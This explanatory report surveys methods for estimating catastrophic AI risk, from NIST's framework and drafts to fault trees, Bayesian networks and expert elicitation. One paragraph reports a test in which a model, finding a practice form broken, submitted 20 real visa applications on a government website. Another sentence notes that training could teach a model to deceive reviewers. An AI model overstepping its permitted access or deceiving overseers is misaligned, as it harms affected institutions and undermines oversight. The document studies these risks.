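| Map | Identify risks in context | List unintended uses and misuses, look for high-consequence scenarios, rate their impact, check effects on human rights | Repeat the work after training, estimate deaths, consult historians and social scientists |
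| Measure | Rate how trustworthy a system is | No separate guidance | Search for unexpected abilities with red teams and automatically generated tests |
| Manage | Reduce, avoid or accept risks | Declare some uses unacceptable or high-risk, prevent and remedy human rights harms | Release in stages, limit each increase in computing power, install off-switches |
| Govern | Set policies and responsibilities | Report risk factors and incidents | Divide duties between a model's developer and the companies that build on it |

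In the power grid example, a company following the draft would first bring together staff from product development, operations, policy, ethics and security. They would search for ways to misuse the model, using published catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, which describes known techniques for attacking AI systems. They would classify each misuse as either an attack on the model or, like the grid attack, a use of the model to attack someone else. The team would add the grid attack to the company's risk register, the list of risks that managers review, and revisit it at major milestones or at least once a year.

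Next, the team would consider who could suffer, from the company to the whole nation. The draft lists "damage to or incapacitation of a critical infrastructure sector" among the harms to consider. Barrett and colleagues tell assessors to look deliberately for scenarios with high consequences for society, including novel ones and ones whose probability they can't yet measure. For very powerful systems, they suggest asking whether the answers would change if assessors looked more than a year ahead. They also want companies to decide in advance which events should prompt a new assessment, such as a safeguard failing or a much more capable system arriving early.

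Under the reporting guidance, the company would then tell outsiders about the factors it had found, leaving out details that would help an attacker. After an incident, it would fill in as many of the AI Incident Database's fields as it could. The database is a public collection of reports on harm from AI.

### Rating an outcome as catastrophic

Barrett and colleagues rate the size of a possible harm on a five-level scale adapted from SP 800-30, NIST's guide to assessing the risks of information systems. The lowest level, "very low", means negligible effects. The next two levels cover limited and serious effects, "high" means a "severe or catastrophic" effect, and "very high" means several such effects. An assessor can use the scale to rate harm to a company, to individuals or to society as a whole.

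Their main addition was a list of features that could make an AI system's effects catastrophic for society:

- the same flaw could cause failures in several essential services at once;
- effects could build up, coincide or make each other worse across a society, including bias that affects a large share of the population;
- the system has many high-impact uses or misuses beyond its intended one, or can help to improve the most advanced AI systems;
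- its designers gave it a goal that stands in poorly for what they want.

The second item covers small harms that can add up to a major one. It also covers events that are unlikely in any one year but can become much more likely over time. A 1% chance each year, for example, comes to about 40% over 50 years. Other harms it covers appear only when people put a system to new uses, or only when something else goes wrong at the same time.

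An assessor can use this list without statistics, which fits Baum's view that developers may be better at judging factors than probabilities. But the list does not weight the factors, and a system with two of them might be far more dangerous than one with all four.

The scale is also too coarse at the top. Any severe harm involving loss of life qualifies as "high", so one death from a faulty medical device could get the same rating as hundreds of deaths in a blackout. A disaster that killed millions could rate no higher than "very high". Barrett and colleagues partly addressed this in their plans for the later profile by suggesting that the rating be followed by an estimate of deaths or years of healthy life lost. They pointed out that numbers could show which scenarios are orders of magnitude worse than others.

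They did not draft a matching scale for likelihood. SP 800-30 has one for accidents, but its lowest category covers everything that happens less often than once in ten years, so a disaster expected once in 20 years would share a category with one expected once in 20,000 years. Without a way to separate them, an assessor can't use the formula that Baum recommended, because only C has a rating.

### What the Berkeley group left for later

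Barrett and colleagues thought some subjects needed more research before NIST could write about them. These included how to check whether a system pursues the goals its designers intended, how to measure the breadth of its abilities, and how to judge whether it could repeatedly improve itself. They asked NIST to put these subjects on its roadmap for later versions.

The largest item was the profile for general-purpose AI. Its detailed requirements would apply mainly to the few companies that build the most advanced models. Businesses that build products on those models would follow only a few parts, and makers of small, narrow systems could ignore it. This was partly to answer the objection that guidance on catastrophe would burden thousands of companies whose software can't cause one.

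Barrett and colleagues suggested that developers at most triple the computing power used for training at each step, and test for new abilities and failures before going further. Moving from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, the level at which California's law applies, would then take at least three steps, with two intermediate models to test. They proposed this because it is hard to predict what larger models will do. They acknowledged that testers might still miss a dangerous ability in an advanced system, so finding no problems at one step would not prove that the next one was safe.

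They also suggested keeping models away from live web forms while they learn, and treated the ability to submit such forms as a sign of high risk. Something close to what they had in mind happened in 2026. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. The episode was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that assessors can spot a useful warning sign without knowing the probability of the harm.

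The profile would also have asked companies to set limits beyond which risk is unacceptable. Its example of unacceptable risk was a system that could cause physical harm and had a "substantial chance" of pursuing the wrong goal in a way its developer could not detect or prevent. Barrett and colleagues did not say how large a chance counts as substantial, and the companies' own frameworks later had the same gap.

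### The framework NIST published

NIST released version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which is close to what Baum asked for, and it counts harm to society as well as to individuals and organisations. The framework advises organisations to safely stop developing or deploying any system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks sufficiently. However, it gives no test for deciding when a catastrophic risk is present, and it leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance.

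The main provision on probability is Map 5.1. As Barrett and colleagues quote it, organisations should ensure that the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact" are "identified and documented". The estimates can rest on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, outside feedback or "other data". These sources may be enough for common failures, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong prices. But for a catastrophe that has never happened, past uses and incident reports contain no cases to count. An assessor could document the likelihood of the grid attack by writing "unlikely" beside it, without giving a calculation.

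In Measure 3.2, NIST also asks organisations to consider ways of tracking risks that are hard to assess with existing techniques. This partly meets the Berkeley group's request that assessors not ignore what they can't measure, since the risk at least stays on the list. NIST did not include the five-level scale or the catastrophe factors in the framework. Barrett and colleagues concluded that NIST had treated large-scale risks more as a challenge to acknowledge than as a subject for detailed guidance. They had an interest in saying so because they had written the alternative, but the wording of Map 5.1 supports their conclusion.

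NIST kept the framework general so that a hospital buying scheduling software and a company training a frontier model could both use it. Most of the framework's readers had no catastrophic risks to estimate. The Berkeley group accepted this reasoning, so it wanted the more demanding guidance in a separate profile.

### The generative AI profile

In July 2024, NIST published a profile for generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images and other content. The profile lists twelve risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It suggests actions for each relevant item in the framework. One is to plan, before developing a highly capable model, how to test periodically whether it could assist with such weapons or attacks.

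This met part of the request for a profile on general-purpose systems, but NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was already empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Barrett and colleagues had told assessors to do nearly the opposite. NIST's choice is easy to defend for an agency whose reputation rests on measurement, because companies could not test their work against a list of conjectures. But a new kind of disaster may stay out of the guidance until some of the harm has occurred. Like the framework, the profile contains no procedure for turning test results into a probability of catastrophe.

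### The drafts on misuse

A third document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), came closer to a risk assessment for frontier AI. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that people could also use to cause serious harm. The US AI Safety Institute, then NIST's centre for advanced AI, wrote the first public draft, which NIST released on 26 July 2024.

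The draft sets seven objectives for developers: to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, confirm it is under control before release, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about what they have done. For the grid attack, a developer would describe the likely attackers and what they would want from the model, then predict before training whether the model could provide it. After training, it would test the prediction and decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

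Working in this order makes the developer consider attackers as well as the model, which a capability evaluation alone does not do. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted NIST to add threat modelling, which means working out who might attack, what they want and which route they would take. Threat modelling would supply the structure of a risk model, but the developer would still have to find out how often attackers try and how often they succeed.

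NIST's second draft, issued in January 2025, added advice on evaluating models, as well as appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse. It also put more weight on marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the risk that would exist without it. In the grid example, marginal risk is the four additional expected deaths a year. This is the right quantity to ask about, but the draft did not include a method for calculating it.

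Both drafts covered only deliberate misuse, as NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) explains. They left out accidents, systems that pursue the wrong goal, and single flaws that disable several services at once, all of which Barrett and colleagues had listed as possible causes of catastrophe.

| Request | Framework (2023) | Generative AI profile (2024) | AI 800-1 drafts (2024–25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count harm to society | Yes | Yes | Yes |
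| Cover unlikely but severe events | In general terms | Only where evidence already exists | For deliberate misuse |
| Look beyond intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give special guidance for general-purpose models | No | For generative AI | Yes |
| Provide a scale for catastrophic impact | No | No | No |
| Explain how to estimate likelihood | No | No | No |

Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on adoption and competition. The centre's list of announcements at NIST, which runs to November 2026, includes no final version.

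### Revisions and measurement work since 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST different instructions. The plan names the agency in more than 25 actions, according to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March. One is to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, which would not help an assessor estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The revised framework was then still on NIST's list of forthcoming work. NIST had also released outlines of two "zero drafts", early texts that it planned to complete and submit to standards organisations.

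In autumn 2026 NIST began using "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", and the centre became CAISSI. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, updated on 30 September 2026, still links to the AI Risk Management Framework. It also links to a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, one of the high-stakes areas Baum named in 2021.

Most of NIST's new technical work is about how to test AI systems well. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft, AI 800-2, on making benchmark tests valid, transparent and reproducible. A companion document, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse results. In AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) examine how to monitor systems after release, and describe best practices and validated methods as "nascent". In August the agency asked for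 comments on a general framework for evaluating AI in different fields (NIST, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026).

Better tests would improve one of the inputs to a risk model. If two laboratories get different scores for the same AI model's hacking ability, any risk estimate based on those scores is unreliable.

The document closest to the missing method is a draft on uplift, SP 2400-801. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced it on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February 2027. The calculation in the grid example needs an estimate of uplift, because the model raised each group's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 200. Such a change would be hard to measure directly. Suppose an evaluator recruited 50 teams with the model and 50 without it, and asked each to attempt the whole attack on a simulated grid. With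 the example's probabilities, there would be about a three-in-four chance that none of the 100 teams succeeded. The evaluator would have to use far more teams, or measure uplift on easier steps and then estimate the effect on the whole attack.

Even a good measurement would cover only one factor in the risk, and an assessor would need some reason to think that recruited volunteers perform as criminals would.

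NIST has also returned to quantifying risk, though from a company's point of view. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), issued in October, describes a draft on managing technology risks, including "super intelligence", across an organisation. The draft is meant to help organisations quantify risk scenarios "in financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can compare them with other business risks. Baum had asked for harm to society to count in full, but a company can express an event as a loss to itself without estimating how many other people it would hurt.

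### Incidents and near misses

NIST has moved faster on what organisations should do after something goes wrong. It held a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and other groups. NIST's *AI Incident Management* slides set out two lines of work: updating existing cybersecurity advice for attacks on AI systems, and writing recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety.

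The resulting report, IR 8621, came out on 2 November and uses the agency's new terminology. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes it as an account of participants' views on current practice, gaps in preparation, and who should be responsible for what. Future work may include a revision of SP 800-61, NIST's cybersecurity guide to incident response, and new material for companies that develop models. NIST also lists monitoring, collecting evidence, and sharing information about incidents.

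In October, between the workshop and the report, NIST issued voluntary advice with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, on incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate models. Hoefer reports that the day before, a White House task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report incidents to the government.

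NIST's summary of the workshop lists no future work on estimating how likely a catastrophe is. The incident records could still help assessors apply Map 5.1, which relies partly on public incident reports. For example, they could show how often models under test reach real systems and how often someone notices in time. To estimate the chance that such an incident ends in mass deaths, an assessor would also need the probabilities of the later steps, and the records would lack most of these because the incidents stopped earlier.

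## Can the risk be calculated by breaking a disaster into steps?

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace often have to estimate the chance of disasters that have rarely or never happened. In probabilistic risk assessment, they break a disaster into smaller events, estimate the probability of each one and combine the results. The first large-scale use was a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Meltdowns were too rare for their probability to be estimated from past cases, so the study estimated it from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which failed more often.

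Several groups of researchers want to do the same for AI. Security companies and police forces already have records of phishing, stolen passwords and ransomware, which could supply some of the numbers.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the disaster, which engineers call the "top event", and works backwards to its causes. Bell Laboratories introduced the technique in 1962 and Boeing developed it for aerospace, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026). Logical "gates" connect the events. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If two events are independent, their probabilities combine as follows:

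P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction in the second line avoids counting the case in which both happen twice.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) has a simplified example. A drone crashes into a person if it has a damaged rotor (probability 0.7) or goes out of control. It goes out of control if it makes a miscalculation (0.2) or loses messages (0.5). If the causes are independent, the chance of losing control is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the chance of a crash is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.42 = 0.88.

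Suppose the drone also carries a parachute that fails one time in ten. A crash now requires both a fault and a parachute failure, so its probability falls to 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.088. Engineers look for "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. Here every minimal cut set includes the parachute failure, which makes the parachute the best part to improve. Halving its failure rate would halve the risk to 0.044, while halving the chance of a damaged rotor would only reduce the risk to 0.074.

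An event tree runs in the other direction, from an initial event through each defence to the possible outcomes. In a hypothetical example, an intruder gets into a power company's office network. Staff miss 30% of intruders, the barrier between the office network and the grid controls fails to stop 20% of those, and 10% of the resulting power cuts last more than a day.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
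|---|---|---|
| Staff catch the intruder early | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The barrier holds | 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Short power cut | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Long power cut | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.006 |

With 50 intrusions a year, the company should expect a long power cut about once every three years. The probabilities add up to one only because the tree covers a single kind of initial event. A power cut that began with a corrupt employee would need a separate tree.

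*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a related technique, failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers take one component and list how it could fail, why, and with what effect. Its AI example examines the training meant to make a model follow human wishes. This training could fail by teaching the model to deceive, because it rewards answers that trick human reviewers. An extended version of the technique ranks failures by severity and probability. The example rates this failure's severity as "catastrophic" and its probability as "low but non-zero". These ratings are a good reason to study the failure further, but they don't give an assessor a number to put in a tree.

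### A worked example

For deliberate attacks, the basic calculation is

expected yearly damage = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

In the following invented example, fifty criminal groups attack companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An attack has three steps, and each step's probability is the chance that attackers complete it once they have completed the one before.

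| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 3 |
| Get into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Take over an administrator's account | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lock the files | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance that all three steps succeed | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Successful attacks a year | 4 | 13.5 |
| Yearly damage at $5 million each | $20 million | $67.5 million |

No input rises by more than 50%, but the total damage more than triples because the increases multiply. A company that tested only whether its model helped criminals lock files would find an uplift of 50% and miss most of the effect.

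The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises companies for comparing new models with existing AI instead of with a world without it. Suppose the next model raises the damage in the example from $67.5 million to $75 million. That is 11% more than with the current model, but nearly four times the damage without AI. A company could release a long series of models that each passed a comparison with the previous one while the total risk kept rising.

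### Steps that succeed together

An assessor who ignores the links between steps can get a very different answer. The general rule for two steps is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose an attacker must get past two defences, each of which stops nine attackers out of ten. If the two steps are independent, the chance of getting past both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If every attacker who gets past the first defence also gets past the second, the chance is 0.1, ten times as high. With five such defences, the chance could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten, even if the assessor has the right figure for each defence on its own.

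AI makes such links likely, because a model that can defeat one defence can often defeat the next. Suppose an assessor thinks a new model is equally likely to be weak at hacking, with a 0.02 chance of success at each step, or strong, with a 0.18 chance. The chance of completing both steps is the average of 0.02² and 0.18², which is 0.0164. That is 64% higher than the 0.01 the assessor would get by multiplying the average chance for each step (0.1 × 0.1). The assessor can avoid this error by doing the calculation separately for each level of capability and then averaging the results.

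### The six-step method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of calculation into a full procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' safety frameworks. Their method needs records of past attacks, AI models' scores on standard tests, and expert judgement.

1. Assessors choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, the lists that Murray and colleagues suggest give 560 combinations. Assessors keep a small number that are realistic, common in the past or likely to change because of AI.
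2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps of the attack and the damage from a success.
3. They estimate each of these quantities for a world without AI.
4. They match each quantity with a measure of AI capability, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Experts estimate what each quantity would be if criminals had an AI system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given level of difficulty.
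6. A computer combines the estimates by "Monte Carlo simulation". It draws a random value for each quantity from the range that the experts consider plausible, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The output is a range of possible yearly damage, with a probability for each part of the range. An assessor could say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, there is a 90% chance that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. When a company builds a new model, it can run the benchmark and use the score to estimate the risk without consulting the experts again.

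Assessors have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, and they show where a safeguard would help. But Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed list will leave out some routes attackers could take, while an expert who judges a broad step can allow for all of them. Small errors also build up when the estimates are multiplied. If an expert would give a whole stage a 50% chance of success but rates each of its five parts at 70%, multiplying the parts gives only 17%.

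The method accounts for dependence between steps by having experts estimate each one assuming that the previous step succeeded and that the AI system has a given test result. It doesn't account for dependence between the larger factors. A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong about SaferAI's models, suggested that attacks would increase sharply if they became very profitable, and that victims losing too much money would improve their defences. One of the modellers agreed and acknowledged that treating all parameters as independent was a limitation. Ignoring the first effect would make the model's estimate too low and ignoring the second would make it too high, so the direction of the error is unclear.

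### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent invoices to state agencies stealing weapons designs. It used two benchmarks, Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each scenario, it estimated the risk without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a future AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. At the time, the best results were 55% of the tasks attempted on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

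The best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for the amateur fraudsters. A system that could solve every task increased it further. In some scenarios the risk rose mainly because AI brought in more attackers, and in others mainly because it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. It never rose mainly because each attacker made more attempts.

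Two of the scenarios resemble the power grid example. In the larger one, a state-backed team cuts off power to about a million customers. The estimates are based on the assumption that the AI of 2025 could not help much with the sophisticated techniques such an attack would need, but that a system able to solve every benchmark task probably could. Murray and colleagues measured all harm in dollars, however, so we cannot tell from their results whether an attack would pass California's limit of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

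They published the most detailed figures for ransomware attacks on small companies. The table gives the most likely value of each quantity, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile in brackets.

| | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group each year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
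| Total yearly damage | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

For the AI of 2025, the top of the range for yearly damage is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely figure nearly doubles with the stronger system, but the two ranges mostly overlap. Murray and colleagues also estimate $102 million for the same scenario without AI, but they got this figure by multiplying a single best guess for each quantity. It isn't comparable with the simulation results, so it can't be used to judge whether AI makes a difference.

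The source of the estimates is a larger weakness. Nine human experts made estimates, but only for the small-company ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play the part of five experts for the table and for all nine scenarios. In the one scenario both groups estimated, the humans expected AI to increase the risk much more than the model did, in some cases over ten times as much. The figures in the table may therefore be too low.

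The language model may also explain why the estimated risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Its stated reasons were that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But it also gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, and this alone can reduce an average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with a mean of

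(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If a is 1, m is 2 and b is 15, the mean is 4. If the language model reduces b to 5 and leaves the other two values alone, the mean falls to 2.3, although the most likely value is the same.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their results are better evidence that the procedure can be completed than of how much risk AI has added.

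### Probability bands and a wider search

The six-step method starts from a few chosen scenarios, so it can miss a hazard that nobody thought to include. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, proposes a more systematic search for hazards. Assessors start with a description of the AI system, test results, any analysis of the system's inner workings, experience with similar systems and expert opinion.

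The assessors then go through the system's "aspects" one by one, in four categories: capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, "affordances" (what its surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of society it could affect. For the grid attack, the capability might be finding software flaws, the knowledge might concern industrial control equipment, and the affordance might be internet access. The assessors consider whether each aspect is a bottleneck. A model that is good at hacking but knows nothing about control equipment might get no further than the office network. They also consider what would happen if the system did something badly, so that they can find accidents as well as attacks, such as a model that helps to run a grid causing a blackout by mistake.

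Next, the assessors trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is. Murray and colleagues quote the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Assessors choose a broad band for the result because Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities need the kind of historical data that insurers have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0005, or one in 2,000, which would fall in a band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A small error can leave the result in the same band, since the true figure could be nearly twice as high without leaving it. But a consistent bias can move the result to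 another band. If all three probabilities were twice as high, the result would be one in 250, in the next band up.

A ten-level matrix combines the likelihood band with the severity of the harm, which runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. The final report card lists the risk levels and comes with documents explaining the evidence and assumptions behind them. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators to fill in.

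The wider search takes more work, because twenty aspects can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and many of these would need at least a quick look. Murray and colleagues, who have a competing method to promote, call the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming", and the counts above support that description. The bands also make it hard to compare safeguards, because one that halved a risk would often leave it in the same band.

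### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, begin with a limit that a company or regulator doesn't want an AI system to cross. They break this limit into measurable variables and link them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a "node" and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. An assessor gives every node a set of possible states. Nodes with no arrows leading into them get a starting probability for each state. Every other node gets a table showing how the probabilities of its states depend on the nodes that influence it. The probabilities can come from benchmarks, red teams, reports on criminals' methods, historical data and experts.

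Jackson and colleagues sketch such a network for phishing, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. The variables include how well the AI system writes and how well the company filters its email, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious message. They don't calculate a risk, but a small version with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose half of all companies have a strong filter, and there is a 20% chance that a new AI model can write expert-level phishing messages. The chance that an employee opens a message is then as follows:

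| | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 10% | 2% |
| Expert-level message | 40% | 10% |

Averaged over all the possibilities, the chance that an employee opens a message is 9.8%. If tests then show that the model can write at expert level, the assessor changes that node from 20% to 100%, and the chance rises to 25%. If every company then installed a strong filter, the chance would fall back to 10%, so the filters would cancel out almost all of the model's effect. The calculation also works backwards. If an employee has opened a message before anyone has tested the model, the chance that the model can write at expert level rises from 20% to 51%.

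A full network would estimate the probability of each risk level ("low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable") and update these estimates whenever new evidence arrived. Under companies' existing thresholds, by contrast, a model is either over the line or under it, and a result just below the line counts as safe.

Some of the numbers for a phishing network already exist. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in messages that an automated AI system had researched and sent, about the same as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to convert test results into the probabilities that a network needs. Two assessors could therefore derive different probabilities from the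 same benchmark score.

The tables also grow quickly. A node with two influences, each with two states, needs four probabilities, but a node with ten such influences needs 1,024. Assessors can simplify the network by leaving out influences or limiting each step to success or failure, but this loses partial successes and some of the links between events. Someone also has to update the network, including its structure, as criminals and defenders change their methods.

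### Disasters missing from the list

All of these methods rely on an assumption from nuclear engineering that isn't reasonable for general-purpose AI. As Jackson and colleagues explain in their workshop paper, classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. This is reasonable for a reactor, whose parts and operating conditions they know well, but general-purpose AI has no fixed list of uses or failures.

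Wisakanto and colleagues give two reasons why the problem is worse for AI than for other complicated machines. Engineers can draw a diagram of a power network's generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. Developers also keep changing AI systems after release, and an advanced system might fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

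The cyber study shows that a set of scenarios can leave out much of the total risk. Murray and colleagues say that covering much more of the risk from cyberattacks would take many more models, and that a completely new type of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. Their models also handle rare, enormous losses poorly. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that NotPetya, a program that spread by itself from computer to computer in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. That equals more than 12,000 attacks at the ransomware scenario's starting cost of about $0.8 million each.

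The risk of losing control over AI is even harder to calculate, because there is no record of the same kind of disaster happening without AI. SaferAI's modellers are using a more qualitative approach for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that research can show a kind of failure is possible without establishing how likely it is to lead to extinction. It also argues against combining misuse, organisational failure and AI systems that act against human wishes in a single equation, because they can have different causes and need different safeguards.

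Critics are right that the totals omit some scenarios, but their conclusion that the totals are lower bounds holds only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. Those estimates could be too high because Murray and colleagues assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve. Suppose that in the invented ransomware example, the developer's safeguards keep 45 of the 50 groups from getting any help. Those 45 groups carry out 3.6 successful attacks a year without AI, and the other five carry out 1.35 with it. The damage is then about $25 million a year instead of $67.5 million. A model that omits scenarios but makes pessimistic assumptions could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

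An incomplete model can still help an assessor choose between safeguards. In the same example, with AI available to all 50 groups, one safeguard might bring the chance of locking the files back down from 0.3 to 0.2, while another brings the chance of getting into the network back down from 0.6 to 0.5. The first would save $22.5 million a year and the second $11.25 million. If there were really 500 groups, both savings would be ten times as large, but the first safeguard would still save twice as much. Kinds of attack that the assessor left out wouldn't change this comparison unless the safeguards affected them too, or criminals switched to them after a safeguard blocked their usual method.

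The models also make disagreements easier to find. Suppose one assessor expects 13.5 successful attacks a year and another expects 4.5. If both have written down their steps, they may find that they disagree only about the chance of locking the files, which the first puts at 0.3 and the second at 0.1. They can then look for evidence on that step. If both had just written "moderate risk", they might never have noticed that they disagreed. GovAI observes that few published risk models explain how AI's hacking abilities might cause harm, so most of these disagreements are still hidden.

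### Setting limits and choosing safeguards

A model that is good enough to rank safeguards may not be good enough to decide whether an AI system is safe to release. Errors that affect every option equally may leave the ranking unchanged, but checking a system against a limit on total risk requires a roughly correct estimate of the total. US regulators set such a limit for aircraft, according to Murray and colleagues. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft makers can work to that figure because they know their parts and can test them.

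The six-step method is the best of the three for choosing safeguards. Assessors divide an attack into steps, estimate how much AI helps with each, and work out how much harm a safeguard would prevent. The method works best for crimes that already happen often, because assessors need to start from an estimate of the risk without AI.

Bayesian networks are better suited to monitoring a limit. A company has to decide whether a system has crossed the limit with each new model, and often between releases as defences and criminals' methods change. A network can update the probability that the system has crossed it as each piece of evidence arrives. It can also connect a test result to harm, which existing thresholds seldom do. For example, a 2023 draft of OpenAI's safety framework would have allowed a model to count as high-risk if it more than doubled attackers' productivity on important tasks,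 a figure that OpenAI later removed. The figure is clear, but it describes only one node in a network. Depending on how strong defences are, doubling attackers' productivity might do little harm or a great deal.

The two methods overlap, since SaferAI's modellers also write their scenarios as Bayesian networks, and analysts could use a Berkeley network to compare safeguards. The banded approach of Wisakanto and colleagues is more useful earlier, for deciding which hazards deserve a detailed model.

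Even when the calculated total is below the limit, the regulator has to leave a margin for disasters that nobody modelled, and none of the three methods can show how large that margin should be. Jackson and colleagues point out that setting the limit means deciding how much risk is intolerable, which is a matter for society, not statistics. They add that the people who would suffer from a cyberattack usually have little control over the companies whose models made it easier.

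## What can experts, forecasters and insurers supply where data are missing?

A model of the power grid attack needs numbers that nobody has recorded, such as the chance that criminals using a new AI system get from a utility's office network to its controls. Assessors usually have to ask people for these numbers, and expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain and combine their judgements. In a 1990 study of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years (Lorenz and Fritz, *Scalable Delphi*, 2026).

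### Questions, rounds and calibration

Most elicitations follow a similar sequence:

1. A facilitator writes questions with one clear meaning and gives every expert the same evidence.
2. The experts answer calibration questions, to which the facilitator already knows the answers.
3. Each expert privately estimates the unknown quantities, with a range and written reasons.
4. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers and reasons, usually without names.
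5. The experts revise their estimates in private.
6. The facilitator pools the final answers.

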